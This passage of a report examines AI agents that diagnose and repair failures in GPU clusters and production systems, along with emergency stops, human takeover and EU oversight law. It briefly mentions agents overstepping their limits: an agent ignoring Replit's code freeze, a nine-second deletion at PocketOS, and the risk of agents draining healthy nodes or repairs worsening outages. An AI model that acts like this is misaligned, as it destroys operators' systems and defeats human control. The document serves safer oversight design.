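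Estimates of how often network links fail vary widely. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first failure in less than half an hour even if each link lasted five years on average. Five years is about 43,800 hours, which divided by 100,000 links is 26 minutes. Real links may last much longer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Alibaba measured a monthly failure rate of 0.057%. At that rate, 100,000 links would have 57 failures a month, or about one every 13 hours.

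Slow nodes are harder to find because they may not report any error. Lablup, which manages a 63-node cluster with 504 GPUs, cites a study in which slow components affected 59% of large jobs and delayed them by 35% on average. Another study it cites found slowdowns in 42.5% of jobs but attributed them mainly to unevenly divided work and pauses for clearing memory, neither of which would be fixed by replacing a node.

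Silent data corruption is a hardware fault that produces wrong results without reporting an error. Error-correcting codes protect a GPU's memory, but *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) explains that faults in unprotected circuits can still corrupt a calculation. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six interruptions in Llama 3's training to such corruption, and that Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Heavy training loads can trigger defects in chips that would probably pass factory tests.

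In Meta's newer job, engineers traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors or silent corruption to seven servers. Each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 adjacent values out of the model's two trillion jumped by more than ten million. The engineers worked out which server had held those values and confirmed the fault with diagnostic tools.

### The repair ladder

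Operators generally try the quickest and least disruptive repair first:

1. Restart the training process on the same hardware.
2. Reset the GPU.
3. Reboot the node.
4. Drain the node, so that it receives no more jobs, and run full diagnostics.
5. Have a technician reseat or replace the faulty part, then test the node again before returning it to service.

Nobody knows precisely how many failures need only a restart. Kim and colleagues cite 22.7% across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and 73% in a study of 256 GPUs. Even at 22.7%, an agent that always replaced the node first would take a lot of usable hardware out of service.

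NVIDIA's driver reports numbered error codes that help operators choose a response, though the choice can still require judgement. In Lablup's table of these codes, code 94, a memory error that the hardware has contained, needs only a restart. Codes 145 and 149, which report faults in the links between GPUs, need a GPU reset. Code 79 means that a GPU has disappeared from its server, and Lablup recommends a reboot in the table. But elsewhere Lablup suggests that software should respond to code 79 by halting retries and notifying an operator.

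The last two steps take much longer. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes Google machines with more than 100 replaceable parts and a test suite that takes many hours. If a processor seems faulty, a technician first reseats it, then swaps it, and finally swaps the motherboard. The machine goes through the tests again after each attempt, so a wrong guess adds many hours to the repair. Some operators also have to wait for the manufacturer. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month, and many cases needed vendor repair.

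### What existing systems do without an agent

When a training job fails on a GPU, SageMaker, AWS's service for training models, runs a health check. According to AWS's *Cluster repairs for GPU errors*, SageMaker reboots the machine if a reboot or GPU reset can fix the error, and replaces the machine if the GPU is beyond recovery. It tries to repair the cluster up to ten times. If the repair succeeds, SageMaker restarts the job from the previous checkpoint. Otherwise, the job fails.

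Google Cloud checks nodes before and after each job on its training clusters. After a severe error, it drains the node, puts the job back in the queue, then deletes and recreates the node. It skips this recovery if the job has already restarted a set number of times. Customers can also remove nodes by hand, but only one at a time.

Meta uses fixed rules to find the cause of a stalled job. Its software builds a graph of which GPUs are waiting for which, then follows the graph to the GPU that is holding up the rest, all in less than five seconds. Salpekar and colleagues injected about 1,500 failures into test jobs, and the software identified the right server in 97.8% of cases. In the others, it gave a short list that included the right server. Real failures may be messier than injected ones, but an agent would struggle to beat this score.

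Google's HardwareDx is a neural network that predicts which part of a machine has failed. Once it has identified the part, it follows a fixed repair plan, so it isn't an agent. Wen and colleagues compared it in production with the hundreds of hand-written rules it was meant to replace. HardwareDx cut average repair time by 16.1% over 2,567 repair cases on Google's own TPU chips, and by 18.3% over 225 cases on H100 machines. The H100 result is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 3% to 33%.

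Wen and colleagues describe a second way to choose repairs, which rules out any that technicians have rarely used in similar cases. Otherwise, the model might be overconfident about an unusual repair that could damage the hardware. An operator could apply the same restriction to an agent.

Automation of this kind already keeps some large jobs running most of the time. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) reports 97% productive time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Agents are therefore more likely to help with faults that no existing rule covers, or that someone has to trace by reading code.

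### Meta's workflow for communication timeouts

GPUs in a training job exchange results through software such as NVIDIA's NCCL library. Each process in the job, called a *rank*, must take part in the same exchanges in the same order, with data of matching type and shape. If one rank skips an exchange, the others wait for it until a watchdog timer stops the job. The error message shows which exchange got stuck, but the mistake may have happened much earlier. Finding the mistake can take an engineer hours, days or weeks. These timeouts caused 9% of the interruptions in Meta's 32,000-GPU job.

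Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, describe how an agent at Meta investigates. They illustrate it with a typical case:

1. **Group the ranks.** Most ranks are waiting at exchange 812, a few are still at 811, and one has stopped taking part in exchanges.
2. **Walk back to the earliest mismatch.** The ranks agree up to a certain training step. In the next step, one of them leaves early and never reaches the exchange of gradients, the results that GPUs use to update the model.
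3. **Trace it to code.** The agent reads the code for that step and looks for a condition that can differ between ranks. For example, one rank may have caught an error and carried on by itself.
4. **Propose a probe.** The agent suggests a small check at that point, such as one that confirms every rank has made the same decision. If the bug returns, the job fails immediately with a clear explanation.

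An engineer then confirms the cause and fixes the code, for example by making all the ranks stop if one does.

PyTorch, the software framework many of these jobs run on, already has a tool that lists the differences between ranks. The agent can also explain why they differ, because it can read unfamiliar code. The probe is valuable because it tests that explanation before anyone relies on it, whereas the agents in SREGym often settled on the first plausible anomaly. However, Liu and colleagues give only a generic example and no success rate.

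### Anthropic's crashing training jobs

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a live incident in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and little more than some text about the problem. Claude worked through the running jobs, testing one environment setting at a time. It traced the crash to a single obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash reliably, and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says it would normally take two to three days.

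Claude changed one setting at a time, which makes this diagnosis more convincing than one based on telemetry alone. The upgrade had probably changed many things, so a search of recent changes could have turned up several possible causes. Testing settings individually meant Claude could tell which one was responsible. An operator can let an agent run such experiments on a few nodes set aside for testing, without giving it permission to change every job.

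Anthropic chose this case to show what its own model can do, and also supplied the estimate of how long a person would take. It reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. That figure covers far more than incidents, but it suggests that some investigations will still fail.

### AMD's diagnostic skills and Microsoft's GPU fleets

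The GPU maker AMD publishes diagnostic "skills", which are written procedures for a coding agent to follow. In *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale* (Huang and Gu, 2026), the agent first reads a failed job's log to classify the problem, then queries telemetry from the GPUs, servers and network to find the cause. It runs in a container where it can read logs and source code but can't submit, change or cancel jobs, so its mistakes can't interrupt anyone's training.

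In one case, a job on 24 nodes was running 23% slower than it should. The agent found that only four of the nodes had been resending network data when the job slowed down. An engineer restarted the job without those four, and its speed rose by 30%, back to normal. In another case, the hardware was healthy, and the slowdown came from a change in how the model distributed work among its parts. An agent that assumed a hardware fault might have drained healthy nodes.

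These are AMD's own accounts of successful cases. Huang and Gu acknowledge that the agent solved several of the problems only after repeated analysis and correction. They have since added the lessons to the agent's instructions, so the same cases can't show how well it would handle new ones. They also warn that several simultaneous faults can mislead the agent, and want people to verify any high-impact recommendation.

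*SIGMA* (2025) describes a fully automated repair process at Microsoft Research in which an agent plays a part. The cluster had about 2,000 AI chips of a new type, with many undocumented faults. Rules deal with known faults. For unknown ones, the agent compares nodes until it finds a single abnormal one, and other software turns the finding into a new rule. The platform isolates the faulty node, moves its jobs elsewhere, and follows a fixed repair procedure. If the hardware is beyond repair, the platform files a ticket that triggers the machine's replacement. The new machine must pass a set of tests before it receives any work.

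The share of hardware failures that the platform handled without a person rose from 43% in March 2025 to 98% in July. It had already reached 87.5% in April, when rule-based detection and recovery began. Most of the improvement may therefore have come from the rules, and the engineers were also learning how the new chips behaved.

Microsoft also has agents that repair routine faults in GPU fleets across several US data centres. The safeguards include a fixed set of permitted actions and autonomy granted in stages, according to the abstract of *Supercomputers and AI Agents for Self-Remediation at Azure High Performance Computing* (Iruretagoyena, 2026), a talk scheduled for December 2026. The abstract also reports that the number of people needed for this work now barely changes as the fleet grows. It gives no figures for wrong repairs, so other operators can copy the design without knowing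 how well it works.

Other companies still leave the final steps to people. *ARGUS* (2026), which covers clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, reports that engineers still have to confirm root causes, although early trials with agents cut diagnosis from tens of minutes to a few. NVIDIA's agents recommend repairs, which people then carry out, according to ZenML's summary of a company talk, *Purpose-Built AI Agent Hierarchies for GPU Infrastructure Reliability* (2026).

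### Software faults that look like broken hardware

A software fault can produce an error message that points to a particular machine. In one of AMD's cases, a training job stopped with a message that two of its tasks had crashed. But one of those tasks had just completed a training step and then logged the report of its own crash, which a crashed process can't do. The agent checked the 15 minutes in which both tasks had supposedly been down and found that their GPUs had drawn about 900 watts throughout, the same as a healthy neighbour. The fault was in the software that checks whether tasks are running. Draining the two nodes would have removed 16 healthy GPUs and left the bug in place.

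NVIDIA suggests using where an error recurs to tell software faults from hardware faults. If the error recurs at the same training step and in the same rank, even when that rank runs on a different node, the cause is probably software. If it keeps appearing on one node without that pattern, hardware is the more likely cause. An agent can test this by rerunning the failed step on other nodes before it requests a repair.

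Some systems use a language model to decide whether the infrastructure or the user's code caused a failure. *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that reads about 500 lines of log around the first error. If it attributes the error to the infrastructure, it starts a predefined recovery without human approval. A mistake could be serious if many jobs share the same bug. In Anthropic's incident, an agent that attributed each crash to a bad node could have drained much of the cluster while the debugging flag kept crashing jobs.

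### Bad nodes, reboot loops and lost evidence

An intermittent fault can disappear during a test, so the faulty node goes back into service. If a fault shows up in one test run out of five, ten runs in a row will still miss it 11% of the time. The node's history is often better evidence than its latest test. At Lablup's cluster, 3 of 63 nodes accounted for more than half of all exclusions from large jobs, and Meta's seven bad servers caused an average of five interruptions each. Operators can keep a node out of large jobs after its second unexplained failure, whatever the tests show. They should attach the history to the physical machine and its parts, because a recreated node may have the same name but run on different hardware.

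Retrying a failed job can waste a lot of time if the cause of the failure remains. Lablup's software restarted failed jobs automatically after about ten minutes. Of 12 series of retries, four got training going again, three of them on the first retry. Another series failed 30 times in a row. Most of the unsuccessful series involved software or network problems that a restart could not fix. One job was delayed for a long time because technicians had replaced hardware but nobody had renewed the GPU licences, so it never had enough nodes to start. These results support one or two quick retries, followed by longer waits and then a call to an engineer.

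SageMaker's limit of ten repairs applies to a cluster, and Google Cloud's restart limit applies to a job. A bad node that interrupts ten different jobs once each would not necessarily trigger either limit, so an operator also needs to limit how many times software may reboot the same node.

Each reboot can also erase evidence of what went wrong. Meta keeps its communication records temporarily in the server's main memory, which a reboot clears, so its software has to collect them every 5 to 20 seconds. AMD's tools write their telemetry to disk so it survives a crash. Before an agent resets or recreates a node, it should copy the driver's error log, the state of each process and the recent communication records to another machine. If the node is too broken for that, the agent should save whatever the rest of the cluster recorded about it.

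### Firmware changes across a fleet

Firmware is the software built into a device such as a disk or GPU. Every device of the same model may run the same version, so one bug can affect thousands of nodes, including the spares. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a firmware bug left a growing number of disks unable to store new data. Removing a faulty server helps only until another disk fails the same way.

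An agent may be right that new firmware would fix a problem but cause a much larger one by installing it on every node. Suppose an update makes each node fail once every 30 days on average. If the operator tries it on ten nodes for a day, the chance of seeing a failure is only 28%. On a fleet of 1,250 nodes, the update would cause about 42 failures a day, compared with about three at Meta's usual rate. A trial on 100 nodes for three days would produce about ten failures, which the operator should notice.

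An operator can let an agent recommend firmware changes and prepare a trial, but a person should approve each larger stage of the rollout. Firmware can be harder to reverse than an ordinary software release, so the operator should test rolling back to the old version during the trial.

### Corrupted results that reach the model

Removing a GPU that silently corrupts data doesn't repair a model that has already learned from the wrong results. During training, the GPUs combine their gradients, so an error on one can spread to all of them. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that some errors fade as training continues, while others distort later updates and leave lasting damage. The size of the initial error doesn't reliably predict which will happen.

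Faults detected early take little work to repair. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) introduced faults into training and repeated the most recent step whenever they detected a suspicious update to the model. This effectively limited the damage. Their largest model had 1.3 billion parameters, so the method still needs testing on models hundreds of times larger.

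Late detection wastes far more work. Suppose a job on 10,000 GPUs saves a checkpoint every two hours, and an evaluation reveals corruption that began 30 hours earlier. The last 15 checkpoints may all be corrupted. Automation that restarts from the latest checkpoint would then reload the corruption, even on healthy hardware. Going back to a clean checkpoint would discard 300,000 GPU-hours of work. An agent should therefore stop the job and have a person choose the checkpoint, and it must never delete old checkpoints to free space.

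To find the faulty server, Meta runs a short training job on a single server in a mode that always gives the same output for the same input. Engineers repeat the job and compare the saved models. Healthy servers produce identical results, so any difference identifies a suspect. Detecting a server that corrupts data only occasionally may still take many runs.

### Why most flagged GPUs may be healthy

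Operators also test GPUs before anything has failed, and an agent that acts on these results can remove far more healthy hardware than faulty hardware. Suppose 10 of 10,000 GPUs are faulty. A test catches 99% of the faulty ones but also wrongly flags 1% of the healthy ones:

faulty GPUs flagged = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

healthy GPUs flagged = 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9

The test flags about 110 GPUs, but only about 10 of them (9%) are faulty. Draining a GPU usually means draining its whole node. If the flagged GPUs are all in different nodes, an agent that drains all those nodes removes 880 GPUs, nearly 9% of the cluster, to remove about 10 faulty ones.

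The same test is much more useful after other evidence has narrowed the search. If the logs show that one GPU in a node of eight is faulty, the test will flag that GPU 99% of the time and produce an average of 0.07 false alarms, so about 93% of flags will be correct. Similarly, the reported precision of over 95% for HardwareDx doesn't apply to a scan of the whole fleet, because Google uses HardwareDx on machines that have already failed their tests.

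A second test with the same accuracy helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first test's:

| Stage | Faulty GPUs | Healthy GPUs | Share that is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cluster | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Flagged by both tests | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |

Repeating the same test may not be enough. If half of the false alarms have a lasting cause, such as a threshold that is too strict for GPUs in a warm part of the building, those 50 healthy GPUs will fail again, and only about 16% of the GPUs that fail twice will be faulty. It is better for the second test to work differently from the first. For example, a speed test could be followed by one that checks a calculation against a known answer.

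Requiring a node to fail both tests before it is removed also makes intermittent faults easier to miss. If the second test catches only half of the faulty GPUs, about five of the ten return to service. Operators should therefore put a node that fails only one test on a watch list and remove it if it fails again.

The operator also needs a cap on how many nodes can be out of service at once. With a cap of 20, the agent can remove at most 160 GPUs, or 1.6% of the cluster. It drains 20 of the flagged nodes, runs the second test, returns those that pass to service, and uses the free places for the next batch. About 11 nodes end up in repair. If the second test takes four hours, testing all 110 nodes takes about 32 hours, and some faulty GPUs keep running during that time. To limit the damage, the agent can start with nodes where jobs have recently failed.

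The right cap depends on the spare capacity, as with any drain. Lablup's large jobs needed 60 of the cluster's 63 nodes, so removing a fourth node would have stopped a large job from starting. A cap also protects against a broken test. If 2,000 GPUs fail a check on the same night, the cause is much more likely to be a change to the test or the driver than 2,000 broken GPUs. The agent would stop after removing 20 nodes, and an engineer could find the cause with almost all of the cluster still running.

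## Keeping people able to take over

Gateways, escalation rules and caps on drained nodes all end with the incident passing to an engineer. The engineer can take over only if they can stop the agent, can reach the broken system, and still know how to repair it. Operators have to arrange each of these separately, because a working stop button doesn't ensure that anyone on shift knows what to do after pressing it.

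### Stopping every agent at once

Google builds its emergency stop into Actus, the gateway between its agents and production. Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it the "Red Button" and intend it for catastrophic, complex outages. Engineers can use it to pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 autonomy across the whole fleet, so that every change needs a person's approval again.

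Pausing helps when a repair under way is doing harm. Blocking new actions stops agents from making further changes to the system while engineers work on it. Revoking L3 lets agents keep helping with the investigation, but their requests can swamp the people who approve them. If 40 agents each propose a change every ten minutes, engineers get a request every 15 seconds. In a large outage, they may do better to block all agent changes.

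The stop works at the gateway, so it doesn't depend on the agent obeying it. An instruction to the agent is much weaker, as Replit's code freeze showed. Hochstein can imagine engineers fighting agents that keep attempting repairs. But a gateway can't recall a command it has already passed on, and the deletion at PocketOS took only nine seconds. The stop should also cover conventional automation, such as the failover that AWS's engineers switched off 2 hours and 44 minutes after detecting the load balancer problem in October 2025.

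Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't specify what state a paused repair is left in. That depends on the repair, as these invented examples show:

| Repair | When the stop arrives | What a simple pause leaves | Safer response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back 20 payment processes one by one | After the seventh | Seven processes on the old version and 13 on the new one | Stay there if both versions can run together, otherwise return the seven to the new version |
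| Drain a region | With 60% of its traffic moved | Traffic split between the region and its neighbours | Hold the split while an engineer checks capacity |
| Restart a database | After it has shut down | No database | Finish the restart |
| Update a GPU's firmware | Halfway through the write | A GPU that may not start again | Finish this GPU and update no others |

The operator has to decide beforehand how an agent should respond to the stop button during each repair, because an engineer who presses it in an emergency won't know which step every agent has reached. The operator must also make sure the engineer can break an agent's lock on a network device if the agent stops while holding it.

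Operators can test the stop button on a running copy of the service. They start a slow repair, press the button at a different step each time, and check the system's own change log to see when the changes ended. If the agent makes a change every 10 seconds and the stop takes effect after 30 seconds, the agent will make three more changes. AI Operator can start further agents, so the test should include a repair that several agents share. It should also cover changes that other software carries out for the agent. For example, if an agent has set Kubernetes to run two copies of a program instead of ten, Kubernetes will keep removing copies after the agent has stopped, unless the stop also restores the old setting.

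### Reaching the system when its own tools are down

A stop button on an internal web page is useless if engineers can't open the page. Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 shows how much access a company can lose at once. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously*, a 2022 talk by Richard, an employee of Facebook's parent company, Meta.

Facebook (2021) traces the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity took down every connection. Facebook had a tool that audits such commands, but a bug kept it from stopping this one. The company's DNS servers were still running, but each was designed to withdraw its address from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centres, because that normally indicates a bad connection. With the whole backbone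 down, they all withdrew their addresses, and nobody outside could find Facebook's servers.

The engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. Their out-of-band network, a separate route for managing equipment when the main one fails, was down too, though Facebook doesn't explain why. The loss of DNS also broke many of the internal tools for investigating outages. Facebook had to send engineers to the data centres, where strict security slowed them down and the routers were hard to modify even with physical access. Facebook still considers the security worth the slower recovery, since it helps every day and outages like this should be rare.

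A repair agent inside that network would probably have been cut off too. To find such dependencies in advance, an operator can list everything an engineer needs during an incident, including the paging alert, the login, the chat channel, the runbooks, the agent's record of its changes and the stop button, and test whether each still works without the production network, DNS or the company's usual sign-in system. Any item that fails needs a substitute that doesn't depend on those systems, such as an offline copy of the runbooks or an emergency account with its own login. The agent must not be able to read that account's credentials, and any use of them should alert the security team.

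### When the model is part of the outage

Operators who buy their model from an AI company also depend on that company's uptime. Runtime's *Anthropic is still struggling with Claude reliability* describes a series of outages in early 2026. In one, several versions of Claude went down for several hours. In another, a database slowed down after routine maintenance, which blocked new and refreshed sign-ins to Claude Code. An engineer paged during that outage could have been locked out of the tool.

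Runtime also reports that ChatGPT had barely "two nines" of availability, or 99%, over one quarter, which is nearly 22 hours of downtime in 90 days. At that rate, an operator with 20 incidents a month would have to handle two or three a year without its agent, if the model's outages were unrelated to the operator's incidents. But they may coincide. Anthropic runs Claude partly on Google's and AWS's chips, so a failure at a cloud provider could affect both a customer's service and the model meant to repair it. A big cloud outage might also prompt thousands of agents to call the same model at once.

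The dependence becomes circular when an agent repairs something it needs to run. According to his conference biography, Palcuie has to "fix Claude without Claude when it goes down". An ordinary company can have a smaller version of this problem. If an agent changes a network route that carries its own connection to the model, it may cut itself off and be unable to reverse the change. The operator can guard against this by setting the network device to undo the change automatically unless it receives confirmation within five minutes.

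A second model from another provider is a useful backup, but it has to pass the same tests as the first. Replacing the model in Stratus nearly halved its mitigation rate on SREGym. The operator also needs fixed scripts for the most common repairs and engineers who can work without any model.

### What automation does to the people who supervise it

Engineers who rarely repair anything may not be able to do it when the agent fails. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in process plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to people. Operators then get less practice but are expected to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because people rarely have to step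 in.

Suppose six on-call engineers share 240 incidents a year, or 40 each. If an agent resolves 90% of the incidents, each engineer handles only the four a year that the agent couldn't solve.

Bainbridge writes that people find knowledge harder to recall when they seldom use it, and that they develop it only by using it and seeing the results. Classroom teaching without practice is therefore a poor substitute. She reports a concern that automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never acquire the same skills. Organizations that use AI agents may now rely in the same way on engineers who learned the work before agents arrived.

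People who take over suddenly also lack an up-to-date picture of the system. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An engineer paged during an outage doesn't have that time. Under a 99.9% availability target, 15 to 30 minutes of total outage would use roughly one third to two thirds of the month's allowed downtime. A good handover summary shortens the time needed to catch up, but the engineer still has to work out what the summary implies.

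Watching the agent all day doesn't keep people ready to take over. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little happened. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, the agent could keep the latency of the shop's payment service acceptable by restarting it more and more often. Operators should graph the number of repairs and set an alarm on it.

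### How strong the evidence is

Bainbridge's evidence comes from industrial process control and aviation, and her short paper gives hardly any numbers. For skill loss, she cites studies of operators who had to move a process to a new level. Experienced operators did it smoothly with few actions, while inexperienced ones overshot and corrected repeatedly. Because this compares two groups, it doesn't show how much one person's skill declines after a year of supervising a machine. Her points about memory and feedback are more relevant to incident response than her warning about fine control and timing, because incident response consists mostly of diagnosis.

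The studies Bainbridge cites on computer assistance gave mixed results. In one, operators performed worse with the computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. In another, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. Pilots in a third study reported planning less deeply under autopilot in abnormal flying conditions, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Bainbridge reports a suggestion that the autopilot left them free to think. An agent that gathers telemetry could similarly free an engineer to think.

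On over-trust, she cites an observation that people let the computer do most of the work when they had little to do, but often overrode it when they were busy. If engineers behave like this, they will leave the agent alone on quiet nights and override it in large outages, when they know least about what it has done.

Evidence from software operations is mostly experience and opinion. Palcuie discusses new colleagues trusting Claude, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues discuss rubber-stamping, but neither source measured how often these happen. Google's A/B test showed that AI hypotheses speed up mitigation, but the published result doesn't cover how the same engineers perform without them. Skill loss among on-call engineers is therefore a plausible risk of unknown size.

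### Should people still respond first?

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that companies designed on-call work around the scarcity of human attention. They set alert thresholds high to avoid waking engineers, so they ignore small warning signs. An agent can investigate every sign, even a queue slightly longer than usual for that day of the week, and may catch a fault before customers notice. Tane wants agents to fix what they can and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence ready. When an agent finds the cause, it should write the code change that removes it. It would also test every new code change against live telemetry before release to reduce the number of incidents.

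Tane recommends a cautious first trial in which a team gives an agent read access, assigns it the team's noisiest alert for two weeks, and counts how often the engineers concluded anything that the agent had missed. The trial takes little effort and shows whether the agent can handle false alarms. It can't show whether the agent would recognise a novel incident, because a noisy alert is by definition a familiar one.

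Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that artificially preserving manual intervention skills is counterproductive because those skills don't scale. Practice won't let an engineer keep pace with a fourfold increase in code changes, but an hour spent designing a capacity check protects the service in every later incident, whether an agent or a tired person requests a drain. They want engineers to define the limits on agents, verify the data used to test them, and supervise their behavior.

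This argument is strong for routine repairs, but the new work depends on knowledge that engineers gained by doing the old work. To produce Google's gold labels, someone has to know which mitigation was right, and to write a check that blocks a harmful drain, someone has to foresee how a drain can go wrong. Safeguards also fail, and when Facebook's audit tool did, engineers had to repair the network on site.

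Palcuie worries about what engineers will learn if Claude finds the error and suggests a rollback that works, and they only have to approve it. He thinks senior responders are good because they have been through many outages and have watched others debug them. He learned Anthropic's systems by being on call alone for his first three months, which he describes as fast and effective but very stressful. Junior engineers will lose the easier incidents that would have prepared them for a hard one. Palcuie also argues that small teams that get paged for their own system work hard to remove the causes, and that this pressure disappears if an agent handles the pages. Tane would presumably answer that the agent removes the causes too.

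Hochstein fears an incident that agents have already made worse by the time people step in. He doesn't discuss training, but those people would need to be able to work out what the software and the agents are doing together. He expects better models to make this harder. Engineers can predict what a colleague will do, but a more capable agent may behave in more complex ways without becoming more human-like.

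Palcuie, Hochstein and Google disagree less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Palcuie would gladly hand obvious rollbacks to agents, Hochstein expects agents to fix many incidents, and Google still gives novel incidents to people. They disagree about whether an agent will recognize, before it changes anything, that it can't handle an incident, and about whether engineers who design safeguards and review agents' work will still be able to repair a system themselves.

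Operators could collect evidence on both. For the first, they can record whether the agent called a person before or after its first harmful change in each severe incident. If agents nearly always call in time, Tane is right about the order of response. Agents misread SREGym's failing disk every time, which suggests they don't yet. For the second, a company could have some engineers work with the agent and others without it for six months, then have both groups repair the same injected faults without it. The test would need many participants, because with six engineers in each group and repair times that typically vary by 10 minutes from person to person, it would reliably detect only differences of about 18 minutes or more.

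The AWS outage of October 2025 partly supports Palcuie's side, because engineers had to work out a repair without an established procedure. This took expertise, but the outage doesn't show whether they had gained it by handling routine incidents or by designing the system.

### Keeping skills in use

Until better evidence exists, regular practice is a low-effort precaution. Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand briefly in each shift, or giving them simulator training if that is impractical. For an on-call team, this could mean that engineers handle one in four routine incidents themselves. The six engineers with 240 incidents a year, 216 of them routine, would then each handle nine routine incidents for practice, in addition to four hard ones. The team should choose partial failures where a few extra minutes do little harm, and keep the fixed alarms and the gateway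 switched on.

The agent can investigate these incidents too, as long as nobody sees its answer until the engineer has settled on a diagnosis. The operator can also use that diagnosis to test the agent, since the agent didn't influence it.

Drills cover failures that are too rare or too dangerous to practise on live customers. Facebook runs "storm" exercises in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. During the October 2021 outage, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts, and restoring everything at once could have damaged electrical systems or overloaded caches. Engineers used what they had learned in the drills to increase the load gradually, and no further system-wide failure followed. However, Facebook had never practised losing its entire backbone, and said it would look for ways to simulate that.

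A team with a repair agent should hold some drills in which the agent is unavailable and others in which it has already made two wrong repairs. The second kind is closer to Hochstein's scenario. Bainbridge points out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training should teach general strategies instead of fixed responses. Whoever runs the drill can choose a fault the participants have never seen and judge how they narrow down the cause.

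Writing postmortems also trains engineers, and agents can take that training away. Palcuie used to assign postmortems to less experienced engineers because the work taught them how the system's parts interact. Claude now writes a readable draft, and Palcuie's team has it insert a to-do for a person wherever it isn't certain. Operators could have the agent write the timeline and a junior engineer write the analysis of causes, which Claude does badly.

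Approvals need checking as well. Each month, a second engineer can judge a random sample of the proposals again without seeing the first decision. If 5% of approvals are wrong, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and three months of samples have a 95% chance. Asking engineers to type a comment before they approve may not help much. Bainbridge notes that people who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Asking which reading should change if the repair works would be more useful, because an engineer can't answer that without thinking about the diagnosis.

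She also warns against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep people alert, because people will stop trusting the system. Operators who test reviewers with deliberately wrong proposals should therefore do so only in announced drills.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware that they may rely on them too much, override or reverse their output, and stop them in a safe state. A stop button that left a database restart half-finished would probably not meet the last requirement. Under Article 26, companies that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

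Most repair agents probably fall outside these rules. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the relevant high-risk category covers safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent for an online shop falls outside it. For infrastructure companies, the main question is what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, states that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems intended solely for automation, performance optimisation or service efficiency don't have a safety function. However, the amended definition also includes components whose failure endangers people or property, whatever their purpose.

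The European Commission has published draft guidelines with examples, which it says are not exhaustive and may change. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the drafts include an infrastructure system in the category only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. On that reading, a cloud provider's agent that restarts programs and moves traffic out of a region would normally be outside the category, while one that controls fire alarms in a data centre could be inside it. An agent that repairs control software for an electricity grid is harder to classify, because a wrong repair might endanger people. Its operator should get legal advice and check whether the Commission has adopted final guidelines.

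The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the start date of the high-risk duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* adds that systems in use before then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must make theirs comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption may not last long for repair agents, since a new model or set of repair tools might well count as a significant change.

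Companies that provide or use AI systems also have a lighter duty, whether or not the system is high-risk. They must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The amendment softened this duty, which previously required them to ensure a sufficient level of literacy. For an on-call team, a drill based on the agent's past mistakes would be a practical way to meet the current duty.
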